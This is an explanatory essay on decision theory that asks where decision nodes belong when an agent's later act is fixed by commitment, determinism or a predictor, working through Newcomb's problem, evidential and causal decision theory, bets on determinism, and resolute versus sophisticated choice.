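# Which acts count as decisions when later actions are already fixed

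## Decision nodes, predictors and why the placement matters

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options, given what it believes and wants. To apply it to a case, someone first has to build a model that marks some points as decisions, where the agent settles which of several options to take. Everything the agent does not choose at a given decision is part of the environment for that decision, including the weather, other people and the agent's own past.

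People disagree about whether an act still counts as a decision when something has already fixed what the agent will do. A contract might fix the act, or a computer program, or a brain state that someone has scanned and used for a forecast. In an ordinary case, like whether to carry an umbrella, nobody argues about where the decision goes. Newcomb's problem is the best-known case where the answer can change the advice to the agent.

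### Trees, acts and policies

A decision problem is usually drawn as a decision tree. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) draws the tree from left to right, with squares for decision nodes, circles for chance nodes and a reward at the end of every path. The branches leaving a square are the agent's options, and those leaving a circle are events outside the agent's control, each with a probability. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) defines that probability as conditional on the whole path up to the circle, so an earlier decision can change the probability of a later event.

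To compare options, one calculates the expected utility of each: take every outcome the option might lead to, multiply its utility (how much the agent values it) by its probability, and add up the products. *Intervention*, a chapter of an open online textbook, has the example of a friend who tosses a coin and lets you bet on it. Heads wins you $1, tails loses you $1, and staying out leaves you where you were. With a fair coin the bet is worth 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × (−$1) = $0, the same as staying out. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the bet is worth $0.20 and you should take it. (Dollars stand in for utility here, which is harmless so long as the agent values each extra dollar equally.)

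If the friend shows you the coin before you bet, betting is still an act, but you can also follow a rule, such as "bet on seeing heads, stay out on seeing tails". A rule that assigns an act to each situation the agent might observe is a policy. This game has four policies, because you can either bet or stay out after seeing each side of the coin. With a fair coin, betting only on heads is worth $0.50 on average, more than always betting or never betting.

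Writers on decision trees usually call the same thing a "strategy". *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) draws a strategy by erasing every decision branch it leaves out, so that one branch remains at every square. Each square still looks like a decision, although the agent has nothing left to decide there.

### Causal graphs, conditioning and intervening

A tree shows the order in which things happen. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn points out that its branches have no causal meaning, and that showing causes requires a causal graph. The nodes of a causal graph are variables, which can take different values (such as whether it rains), and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. When one variable has arrows to two others, it is their common cause, and the two tend to go together even when neither affects the other.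 For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings.

*Intervention* gives a stranger example, in which the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* can make people ill and also inclines them to adore cats. The illness reduces utility by 1,000 units, and adoring cats adds 1. The decision is whether to adore cats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people adore cats, and that 20% of them suffer from the parasite, compared with 10% of everyone else.

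One way to use these numbers is to condition on the act, which means treating it as information. The probability of Y conditional on X is P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X). Given that you adore cats, the probability of the illness is 20%, so adoring them is worth −200 + 1 = −199, while ignoring them is worth −100 and is therefore better. The other way is to intervene, which means setting a variable from outside and cutting its links to its causes, written do(X = x). The cat variable is then not evidence about the parasite, so the probability of illness stays at the average of 15% either way. Adoring cats is worth −149 and ignoring them −150, so adoring them is now better, even though both calculations use the same graph and statistics.

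MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give the general rule for interventions. Without an intervention, the probability of a full set of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. The intervention do(X = x) removes X's factor from that product and holds X at x. This can change variables downstream of X but not those upstream.

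### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two leading theories of rational choice differ in which of these operations they use, but both are meant to correct the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws the usual lesson that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts. This lesson does not specify what kind of independence is required.

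Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. Brad Armendt finds the formula in Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965. With S running over the possible states and u for utility, it is:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. In David Lewis's version of 1981 the formula is:

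U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. P(K) is not conditional on the act, so an act's expected utility is no higher because the act is evidence for a favourable K. In causal graph notation, where D is the decision variable and U the utility, MacDermott and colleagues write the expected utility for EDT as E[U | D = d, observations] and for CDT as E[U | do(D = d), observations]. There are other versions of CDT, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they agree in cases such as Newcomb's problem.

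### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You stand before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor (a being or device that forecasts the agent's act and sets the payoffs by its forecast) put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would one-box, and left the box empty if it predicted you would two-box. You know all of this except the forecast.

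| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases. The calculations require that figure to hold separately for people who take one box and for people who take two. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists this condition along with a dozen others, one of which is that nobody sees or influences anything backwards in time.

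Nozick saw two seemingly valid ways to reason about Newcomb's problem, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts. One is that if you take only the opaque box, the predictor has most likely foreseen it and put the million there. The other is that the boxes' contents are already fixed, so taking both gets you $1,000 more. He reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly over what it is. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that Newcomb, with whom Benford had worked, would have taken one box.

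Suppose first that the decision node comes before the prediction. The agent settles on one-boxing or two-boxing, the predictor picks up what she has settled, and later she does what she settled on. Taking the boxes is then an execution node, a point where she only carries out an earlier decision. Her two options are worth:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

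EDT and CDT agree on the early decision. It has an arrow to the prediction, so intervening on it changes the odds that the box is full by as much as conditioning on it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that even causal decision theorists accept that if you can commit yourself before the predictor examines you, you directly cause the box to be full.

Now move the decision node to the moment when the agent faces the boxes. Let q be her probability that the opaque box is full. Her act has no causal influence on that, so CDT uses the same q for both options:

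One-boxing: q × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of q. An agent who is 99% sure that the million is there expects $991,000 from two-boxing and $990,000 from one-boxing, while one who is 99% sure that it is missing expects $11,000 and $10,000. In the graph, the intervention cuts the arrow from the agent's predisposition to her act, so the act is no longer evidence about the prediction and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

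One-boxers and two-boxers don't disagree only about whether to put the node early or late, because EDT favors one-boxing even at the late node. EDT conditions on the act, so the agent's probability that the box is full is 0.99 given that she one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes. The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as at the early node, although nothing in the late-node model lets her influence whether the box contains the million.

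| Decision node | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | One-box ($990,000 against $11,000) | One-box ($990,000 against $11,000) |
| After the predictor has set up the boxes | Two-box (better by $1,000 for every q) | One-box ($990,000 against $11,000) |

Moving the node changes CDT's advice but not EDT's, at least with these numbers. The EDT entry in the bottom row holds only if the agent knows nothing else that reveals the prediction, which Neal makes an explicit condition of the problem. If both boxes are transparent, she can see whether the million is there, so her act is no longer evidence about it and EDT also recommends two-boxing. Ellery Eells argued (in Spohn's summary) that the same happens when she is aware of her own beliefs and desires, since whatever the predictor detected affects her act only through them.

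A causal decision theorist can accept both entries in the left column without contradiction, because they are verdicts on different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, she may hold that it is rational to prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, but that one-boxing itself is irrational when the time comes.

### What the agent sets

Wolpert and Benford offer a more radical diagnosis, which is that the two camps are playing different games. Let y be the agent's choice and g the prediction. There are two ways to break up their joint probability:

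P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

In the top line's game, the predictor's skill fixes P(g | y), the agent sets P(y), and she should one-box. In the bottom line's game, the predictor sets P(g), the agent sets P(y | g) to be the same for every g, and she should two-box. Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once.

If the agent gives both acts some chance and chooses between them with the same probabilities whatever the prediction, then her choice y and the prediction g are independent. But a predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability α when she one-boxes and 1 − α when she two-boxes. Independence would make those two probabilities equal, which happens only at α = 1/2. If she instead two-boxes for certain, the accuracy forces a forecast of two-boxing with probability α, so her choice determines the odds that the predictor was supposed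 to set. Because this argument holds for almost any accuracy, Wolpert and Benford call the assumption of a perfect predictor a red herring.

Neal objects that the second game leaves out the defining feature of the problem, the predictor's skill. A causal decision theorist can believe that act and prediction go together and still use her unconditional probability for the prediction when she compares options, because only causal dependence matters to her. This seems right as a defence of CDT. The proof is still useful to a modeller, since it rules out a tempting model in which the agent can set a late act freely whatever the forecast, and the predictor's accuracy stays the same however she sets it. MacDermott and colleagues reach the same point when they ask how to measure the quantities that CDT needs. An experimenter would have to assign acts to people at random, in a way the predictor could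 not have foreseen.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

The figure of 99% is far more than the early node needs. Write R for the accuracy. One-boxing is the better early decision when:

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, so the condition is 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. Neal derives the same threshold for EDT at the late node, since the sums are identical. In general, if the visible box holds K and the opaque box may hold M, the threshold is 1/2 + K/(2M). A prize only ten times the visible sum would raise it to 0.55. If the predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher expected value when the two accuracy rates add up to more than 1 + K/M, here 1.001. A predictor that fills the box for everybody is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer,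 so its rates add up to exactly 1 and one should take both boxes.

Nozick thought that each of us would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6. Neal doubts this and expects that many people would still take one. At the early node, one-boxing with that accuracy has an expected value of $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000, so Nozick's guess is hard to reconcile with an early decision that the predictor detects.

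Neal describes predictors that sort people into categories, such as people with a college education and high blood pressure, and forecast whatever most people in the category have done before. Such a predictor might well exceed the 0.5005 threshold. But if it uses only your schooling and blood pressure, resolving in advance to one-box does not change the forecast, so CDT recommends two-boxing even at a node before the prediction. For CDT, the threshold applies to the early node only if R describes what would happen if the agent resolved to one-box or to two-box. A track record alone does not establish that, or that anything has fixed the later act.

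### Decision, execution or environment

If the agent is making a decision when she reaches for the boxes, CDT recommends taking both. If she is executing an earlier decision that the predictor read, the calculation should be made at the earlier point, and it favours taking one box. Her reaching may also be part of the environment of the earlier decision, something she can forecast but not settle in advance. In that case, if she knows that she will take both boxes tomorrow whatever she resolves today, and the predictor can tell, resolving to one-box is worth only $11,000.

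Mixing these readings produces strange results. Imagine a tree with two open squares, one before the prediction and one after, in which the prediction depends only on the first. The best path is to settle on one-boxing, wait for the predictor to fill the box, and then take both, for an expected 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. But if an agent follows this path, the predictor is wrong 99% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that it is right 99% of the time. *Intervention* raises the same doubt when it asks whether winning both the million and the thousand is a real possibility.

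Part of the confusion is verbal, because writers place the decision at different points. Spohn complains that most of the literature uses the same square node for an act and the decision that causes it, which blurs the distinction. He draws them as separate nodes and puts the decision before the prediction. Neal finds this hard to reconcile with the common-sense idea that people can change their minds, and his own version of the problem gives the agent plenty of time to think after the boxes are ready. *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, would allow no decision node once all of the agent's later acts are fully determined. Functional decision theory (FDT) places the choice at the output of the agent's decision procedure, wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure.

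Someone who has to build or judge a model of this kind can take the work in the following order:

1. Find out in what sense the later act is fixed, and what fixes it.
2. If later choices are still open, work out whether the agent can plan them now or has to predict them.
3. If the later acts are fully determined, consider whether to remove every decision node after that point.
4. Ask whether the agent decided before the act, and early enough to affect the prediction.
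5. Consider whether the agent is choosing a policy or the output of an algorithm, instead of a single act.
6. Test the finished model for signs of a wrong placement, like the $991,000 path.
7. Weigh the arguments for the placement that survives, and check how much of the advice depends on it.

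## Finding out in what sense the later act is fixed

Suppose a predictor scans an agent's brain on Monday and fills Newcomb's boxes that evening, and on Tuesday the agent takes only the opaque box. The claim that her act was already fixed on Monday could mean at least four things, and they do not all call for the same model.

### Four ways an act can be fixed

Something may physically force the act. For example, a machine might grip her hand on Tuesday and close it around the opaque box, regardless of what she wants or thinks.

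An earlier commitment may bind her. On Sunday night she decided to take one box and not to reopen the question, and on Tuesday she takes it. Spohn points out that this is ordinary, since people go to bed with a plan and simply carry it out the next morning. In his strong sense, being decided includes the intention to stick to the decision and refuse to reconsider it. A contract with a penalty is weaker. She may have promised to pay a friend $500 if she takes both boxes, but she can still take both and pay, so the contract changes her payoffs without binding her.

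The laws of nature may fix her act through her own deliberation. She walks in undecided, weighs the arguments for ten minutes and picks the opaque box, and the laws together with Monday's state of the universe entail every step of her thinking. She may not know beforehand what she will choose. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, distinguishes not knowing whether a deterministic theory is true from not knowing what it predicts about you. The prediction depends on facts about the past that are too detailed to grasp, so you could be sure of the theory and still have no idea what you will do.

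Lastly, someone may reliably predict an act that is still open to revision. Fusco's example is Dolly, your former roommate, who is only human but very good at predicting your choices. Newcomb's problem as Neal describes it is another example, because people can still change their minds after the scan. He means "can" in the ordinary sense of being free to do so, which does not require indeterminism.

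These descriptions can overlap. Dolly may be good at predicting acts that physics determines, and a predictor who knows about the machine will predict a forced act perfectly.

### Two tests for a decision

Spohn's test is whether the behaviour is under the agent's rational control. He arrives at it by asking how people predict their own behaviour. You can be sure that you will brush your teeth tonight out of habit and drive on the right tomorrow because everybody does. You may be just as sure that you won't hike through a gorge that terrifies you. According to Spohn, the first two predictions are incomplete unless they mention that, on reflection, you would go along with the habit or the convention. If the fear works without such control, then staying out of the gorge is "just an occurrence to reckon with", and the model should not include it as an option. He admits that real psychology is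 less clear-cut.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a test that one can run as an experiment. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. They put a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, where it can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

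Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and learns of the change starts going left. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the mechanism of its movement (the rule for how the movement depends on its causes) has responded to a change in the mechanism of something further downstream.

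A variable can respond to a change without being a decision. If you raise the stakes in a card game, a player may blush more, but she would do so even if blushing had no effect on the game. The next step in the test is therefore to cut off the variable's effects and see whether the response disappears. Once the mouse's movements make no difference to where it ends up, it has no reason to adapt them to the cheese, so the response disappears and its movement counts as a decision.

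It matters when the change happens and whether the agent learns of it. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can take into account, from later changes, which it cannot. They give a thermostat as a borderline case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before and fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

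Using this test to place nodes raises two difficulties. First, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the result depends on which variables the model contains. If the real decision is missing, the test labels its direct effects as decisions instead. If a modeller leaves out Sunday's resolution, for example, the test could mark Tuesday's act as the decision. Second, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the test does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in only one version.

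MacDermott and colleagues prefer a graded measure. They calculate how much better one can predict behaviour by assuming that it serves a given goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. This measure avoids the problem about mechanisms, but they concede that its results may not hold in circumstances other than those tested. Finding out whether an act is fixed requires knowing what would happen if the circumstances changed, so the test by Kenton and colleagues is more useful here despite its vagueness.

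### Changing the payoffs after the scan

Both tests can be applied to the agent in front of Newcomb's boxes. On Tuesday, with the opaque box already filled, an experimenter tells her that the transparent box now holds $2,000,000 instead of $1,000. Taking both boxes is now worth at least $2,000,000 and taking one is worth at most $1,000,000, so EDT and CDT agree that she should take both. This makes the result independent of which theory she follows. (For someone who was going to take both boxes anyway, replace the $1,000 with a bill for $1,000, and see whether she leaves it on the table.)

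| What fixes the act | Rational control on Tuesday | Does the news change the act? | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine moves her hand | None | No | Environment |
| She bound herself on Sunday | Only through Sunday's decision | No | Execution node, with the decision on Sunday |
| Natural law, through her deliberation | Yes | Yes | Decision node |
| Nothing beyond a reliable forecast | Yes | Yes | Decision node |

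The forced act and the bound act look the same on Tuesday, since neither responds to the news. They differ in what would have happened if she had heard the news before Sunday. The machine would have moved her hand anyway, but if she was binding herself, she would have made a different resolution. If she takes both boxes on Tuesday after all, this shows that her resolution did not cover this possibility. She may have bound herself only on the assumption that the payoffs would be the ones she knew about.

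The determined act passes both tests because determinism implies only that the same past and laws lead to the same act. An agent who hears about $2,000,000 is in a different situation from one who doesn't, and she can reach a different conclusion under the same laws. So by these tests, determinism alone is no reason to remove a decision node, although there are other arguments for removing it.

The experiment needs enough time between the scan and the act. Neal discusses Peter Slezak's proposal to build a predictor based on the finding that brain recordings can detect a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal thinks it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between the prediction and the choice. So short a gap also leaves no time to tell the person anything she could act on, so the decision may already be over by the time of the scan.

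A perfect predictor complicates the experiment. Suppose the predictor examined only her brain and forecast one-boxing without knowing the experimenter's plan. If she responds to the news by taking both boxes, the forecast is false, so the predictor was perfect only if nobody interfered. If the forecast would come true no matter what anyone told her, then no news can change what she does, and her act fails the test just as the forced and bound acts do. A predictor that also foresaw the news can stay perfect while she responds to it, but then the news may have affected what the predictor put in the opaque box, and the experimenter has not changed only the payoffs.

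A modeller who writes "perfect predictor" has to say which changes in circumstances the forecast would remain correct under. If that range is narrow, the predicted act can still be a real decision. Anyone can predict that a strong chess player will capture an undefended queen, but she still decides to do it, because she would leave the queen alone if capturing it lost the game.

### Whether a determined act can be chosen

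Some philosophers would not accept that an act is a choice just because it responds to payoffs. Neal reports that in 1977 J. L. Mackie called the question of what to do in Newcomb's problem "idle" if the agent's earlier character determines her choice. Mackie softened this for cases in which her character does not rigidly determine her choice and the predictor is therefore imperfect. In 2018, James Joyce argued that freedom of choice is compatible with the conditions of Newcomb's problem, which he took to include both a predictor that examines the agent's brain state and an agent who is free to reconsider.

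They disagree partly about what it takes for deliberation to have a point. Mackie is clearly right that it has none if the agent's character produces the same act whatever reasons she considers. If she is so stubborn that she would take one box even with $2,000,000 in the other, advising her on Tuesday is useless. But her character can also determine the act by determining how she weighs the reasons. In that case she would not have arrived at the act without asking what to do, so deliberating has a point even though the outcome is fixed, just as working out a sum has a point even though arithmetic already settles the answer.

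Part of Mackie's worry remains. If the past and the laws determine her act, only one of her two options is compatible with them, though she does not know which. To compare the options, she has to imagine taking each, and at least one of these imagined acts requires a different past or different laws. This is usually harmless, but it causes trouble in the bets described below.

### Deliberation and self-prediction

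Isaac Levi defended the thesis that you cannot assign probabilities to your options while you are deliberating about what to do, under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". If this is right, an act you can assign a probability to is not one you are currently deciding about.

Spohn had stated the same principle in 1977. He argued that an agent forms an intention on the basis of her beliefs and desires, and may then come to believe that she will do what she intends. This belief comes too late to help her form the intention, so a model of her decision should leave it out. Therefore no arrows can point into an act node in the agent's own model, because an arrow would require a probability of the act given its causes. An outside observer can still draw an arrow from her brain state to her act.

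Another argument assumes that we can measure your probability for something by the odds at which you would bet on it. Suppose you cannot decide between tea and coffee, and someone offers you a ticket for $9 that pays $10 if you have coffee. You buy the ticket and have coffee. You bet because you wanted to make a dollar, so we can't infer from the bet how likely you were to choose coffee beforehand.

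Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments in 2002 and concluded that an agent can deliberate about what to do while also predicting what she will do. There are good reasons to agree with him. The ticket is a bad instrument because it changes the probability it is supposed to measure, but there may still have been a probability to measure. The agent could also have a probability even if she has no use for it when she makes her choice.

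Spohn himself later qualified the principle. If you decide to bet only if a fair coin lands heads, you can assign a probability of 0.5 to betting. You can also predict your future choices as you predict other people's, by working out what situation you will be in and what it would be rational to do there. The principle is most plausible for the act you are deciding on now.

Even there, certainty causes more trouble than mere probability. EDT conditions on each act, which involves dividing by the act's probability. If the agent is certain that she will one-box, then P(two-boxing) is zero and EDT gives no value for two-boxing, so she cannot compare her options. Fusco mentions ways to define probabilities conditional on acts with zero probability. Without one of them, an evidential decision theorist must give each option a nonzero probability while she deliberates.

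### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed has devised bets in which it matters a great deal what an agent holds fixed when she imagines doing something else. The philosopher Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a version in which the agent is certain that determinism is true. She has to choose whether to raise her arm. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws of nature, makes it necessary that she does not raise it. The payoffs are:

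| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Given determinism, P is true exactly if she keeps her arm down. So she loses $1 if she raises it and wins $1 if she keeps it down. She cannot end up in either of the other two cells. Ahmed and Kment agree that she should keep her arm down, and EDT recommends this too.

CDT recommends the opposite. She has no influence over yesterday or over the laws, so she uses the same probability p for P with both options:

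Raise the arm: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Keep it down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising the arm comes out $9 better under CDT for any value of p, although she knows it will lose her a dollar. Her act passes both tests for a decision, since she would do the opposite if someone reversed the payoffs. The node is in the right place, and the problem is how CDT compares the options there.

Many causal decision theorists use David Lewis's account of counterfactuals to work out what would happen under each option. On this account, if the agent had done something else, the past would have been the same until the act or just before it, and a small violation of the actual laws (a "miracle") would have led to the different act. CDT therefore holds P fixed in the bet on the past.

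Ahmed has another case that goes wrong because of the miracle. Let L be a deterministic principle that the agent is very confident is a law of nature. She can assert L or deny it, and all she cares about is saying something true. It seems obvious that she should assert it. But suppose that L would be true if she asserted it. Given the same past, L then leads to her asserting it. If she denied it instead, with the past still the same, L would have to be false, so her denial would be true. Her denial would therefore be true in every case in which her assertion would be, and CDT cannot rank asserting L above denying it, however confident she is. (Kment accepts Ahmed's verdict in some versions of this case but not in all.)

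One response is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On this view, if she had raised her arm, the universe would have been slightly different all along. This gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases, but Kment constructs another bet that defeats it. The payoffs are the same as in the table, but P now says that the laws, whatever they are, and the state the universe was actually in yesterday together make it necessary that she keeps her arm down. Someone who holds the laws fixed has to treat this P as independent of the act, and so again prefers raising the arm by $9.

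### Elga's pair of bets

Adam Elga has turned the difficulty into a proof, which Fusco sets out in detail. The agent is highly confident in a deterministic theory D. Let H be the proposition that the past was one of those which, according to D, lead to her raising her hand. She considers two separate problems, with the same two acts available in each. The prizes here are only examples:

| | Bet on the theory | Newcomb-style bet |
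|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | $100 if D is true | $1,000,000 if H is true |
| Keep it down | $100 if D is false | $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 in any case |

She should apparently raise her hand in the bet on the theory, because she is confident that D is true. In the Newcomb-style bet, a causal decision theorist keeps her hand down, because she has no influence over H and gets $1,000 more by keeping it down. Elga shows that no single set of probabilities can support both choices if she gives no weight to impossible cases. The impossible cases are those in which D and H are both true and she keeps her hand down, and those in which D is true, H is false and she raises it.

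For the proof, write a for the probability that D and H are both true on the supposition that she raises her hand, and b for the probability that H is true and D false on the same supposition. On the supposition that she keeps her hand down, let d be the probability that H is true and D false, and f the probability that both are false. Raising her hand is better in the bet on the theory if:

a > d + f

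Keeping it down is better in the Newcomb-style bet if 1,000,000(a + b) < 1,000,000d + 1,000, which is the same as:

a + b < d + 0.001

Together these give b + f < 0.001. The 0.001 is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, and a causal decision theorist is supposed to keep her hand down however small that ratio is. So b + f would have to be smaller than every positive number, but Elga assumes that both are positive.

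It is easier to see what goes wrong with some invented numbers. Let the agent be 90% confident in D and 50% confident in H, and treat the two as independent. Suppose also that if D is false, her act makes no difference to H. Her expected winnings then depend on what she holds fixed when she imagines each act:

| Held fixed | Bet on the theory: raise / keep down | Newcomb-style bet: raise / keep down |
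|---|---|---|
| The past | $45 / $55 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| The laws | $90 / $10 | $950,000 / $51,000 |
| Both | $90 / $10 | $500,000 / $501,000 |

If she holds the past fixed, she keeps her hand down in the Newcomb-style bet, as a causal decision theorist should. But imagining either act lowers the probability of D from 90% to 45%, because she has to imagine a miracle in the cases where D would have led to the other act. She therefore bets against a theory that she is 90% sure of. If she holds the laws fixed, she bets sensibly on the theory, but raising her hand increases the probability of H to 95%, and she in effect one-boxes. If she holds both fixed, she gets the two answers she wanted, but for each act she puts 45% of her probability on a case that she knows is impossible.

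### Two replies

Fusco defends CDT by disputing Elga's assumption that the agent starts from the same probabilities in both problems and must, in each, suppose her acts causally, not by conditioning on them. Fusco draws on Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, in which an agent becomes more or less confident that she will perform an act as she thinks about it. Her probabilities for anything connected with the act, such as what a predictor has forecast, change with that confidence. Fusco treats the laws as such a predictor, like Dolly but far more accurate.

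Different starting probabilities would not be enough without the other part of the reply. If the agent gives no weight to impossible cases and holds H fixed, then d equals the probability of H and a is at most d, so raising her hand can never be strictly better in the bet on the theory. The reply also requires the agent to have probabilities for the acts she is deliberating about, which Levi says she cannot have. Someone who accepts Levi's thesis would need a different defence of CDT.

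Kment gives up standard CDT instead. He thinks an agent should assess an option by how likely a good outcome is in possible situations where she takes it and everything her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. She should also assume that the option is compatible with those unaffected facts. This amounts to using EDT on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine her act, using CDT on the assumption that they don't, and taking a weighted average of the results. In the bet on the past, she is certain that they determine it, so only the EDT part counts and she keeps her arm down.

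This gets the bets right, but it has consequences for Newcomb's problem. Let w be the weight on the assumption that unaffected facts determine her act, and suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate either way. The EDT part favours one-boxing by $979,000 and the CDT part favours two-boxing by $1,000, so one-boxing comes out ahead if:

979,000w > 1,000(1 − w)

This holds for any w above about 0.00102. If w is simply her probability that unaffected facts determine her act, she should take one box once that probability is slightly more than one in a thousand. Kment acknowledges that his view disagrees with standard CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem, and that he has to reject the dominance principle behind two-boxing (that one should prefer an option that does better than another however the facts turn out). He argues that there are independent reasons to reject it.

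Neither reply makes it safe to vary an act while holding everything before it fixed, which is what an intervention in a causal graph does, much like Lewis's small miracle. This is harmless in the umbrella case, where nothing of value depends on whether the laws were broken or the distant past was different. A modeller should be more careful when the payoffs depend on a proposition that, together with what the agent already knows, entails what she will do. In Ahmed's bet on the past, the calculation in favour of raising the arm includes a $10 prize that the agent knows she cannot win.

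## Later choices that are still open: planned now or predicted

An agent who would still respond to news about the payoffs on Tuesday has a decision to make that day. If she plans ahead on Sunday, her model has to include Tuesday's choice. She can treat it as a step in a plan that she settles on Sunday, or as part of the environment, in which case she estimates what she is likely to do, as she would for a colleague.

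### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and still get home, but while he hears it he will want to steer towards the Sirens. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, since he gives them one order before the song and the opposite order during it.

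Suppose that before the voyage he values hearing the song and sailing on at 10, sailing past with wax in his ears at 6, and hearing the song and dying at 0. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and ignores that he will change his mind. He leaves his ears open, intending to hold his course, and dies. A sophisticated chooser works backwards. He asks what he would do during the song, concludes that he would steer for the Sirens, and so values open ears at 0 and takes the wax. A resolute chooser also leaves his ears open, but he keeps to his plan when the song begins and gets 10.

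Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast. This is binding because it takes away his later choice. A sophisticated chooser would do the same if the ropes reduced the value of the trip by less than 4.

The economist Robert Strotz analysed such changes of mind in the 1950s. He thought a person who foresees them can either bind himself or look for the best plan among those he will actually follow. In 1976 Peter Hammond contrasted naive and sophisticated choice using the example of a potential addict who would like to try a drug and then stop, but will prefer to carry on once he has tried it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book.

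In a decision tree, the naive and the resolute chooser both treat the later choice node as one they can settle at the start, but only the resolute chooser is right. The sophisticated chooser erases every branch at that node except the one he expects to take. If he is unsure which that will be, he replaces the choice node with a chance node and gives each branch a probability.

A change of mind does not require anything as dramatic as Sirens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how people prefer a large, late reward to a small, early one while both are far off, and then switch when the small one gets close. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, offers two agents $100 next week or $110 in two weeks. They both multiply the value of a payment n weeks away by 0.95 × 0.95ⁿ, and give full weight to a payment they can have at once. Today the two payments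 are worth:

$100 next week: 0.95 × 0.95 × 100 = $90.25

$110 in two weeks: 0.95 × 0.95² × 110 = $94.31

So both agents would like to wait for the $110. But next week they will value the $100 at $100 and the $110 at only $99.28, so they will take the $100 if they are free to choose again. The sophisticated agent predicts this and the naive agent does not, but both end up with $100, because predicting the choice does not prevent it. The prediction does make the sophisticated agent willing to pay about $4 today for a contract that commits her to waiting.

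### Is it rational to be resolute?

McClennen's case for resolute choice starts from a disadvantage of sophisticated choice. Even during the song, Ulysses would presumably prefer hearing it and sailing on to having wax in his ears. If so, the sophisticated chooser ends up with an outcome he likes less, both before and during the song, than one he could have reached by sticking to a plan.

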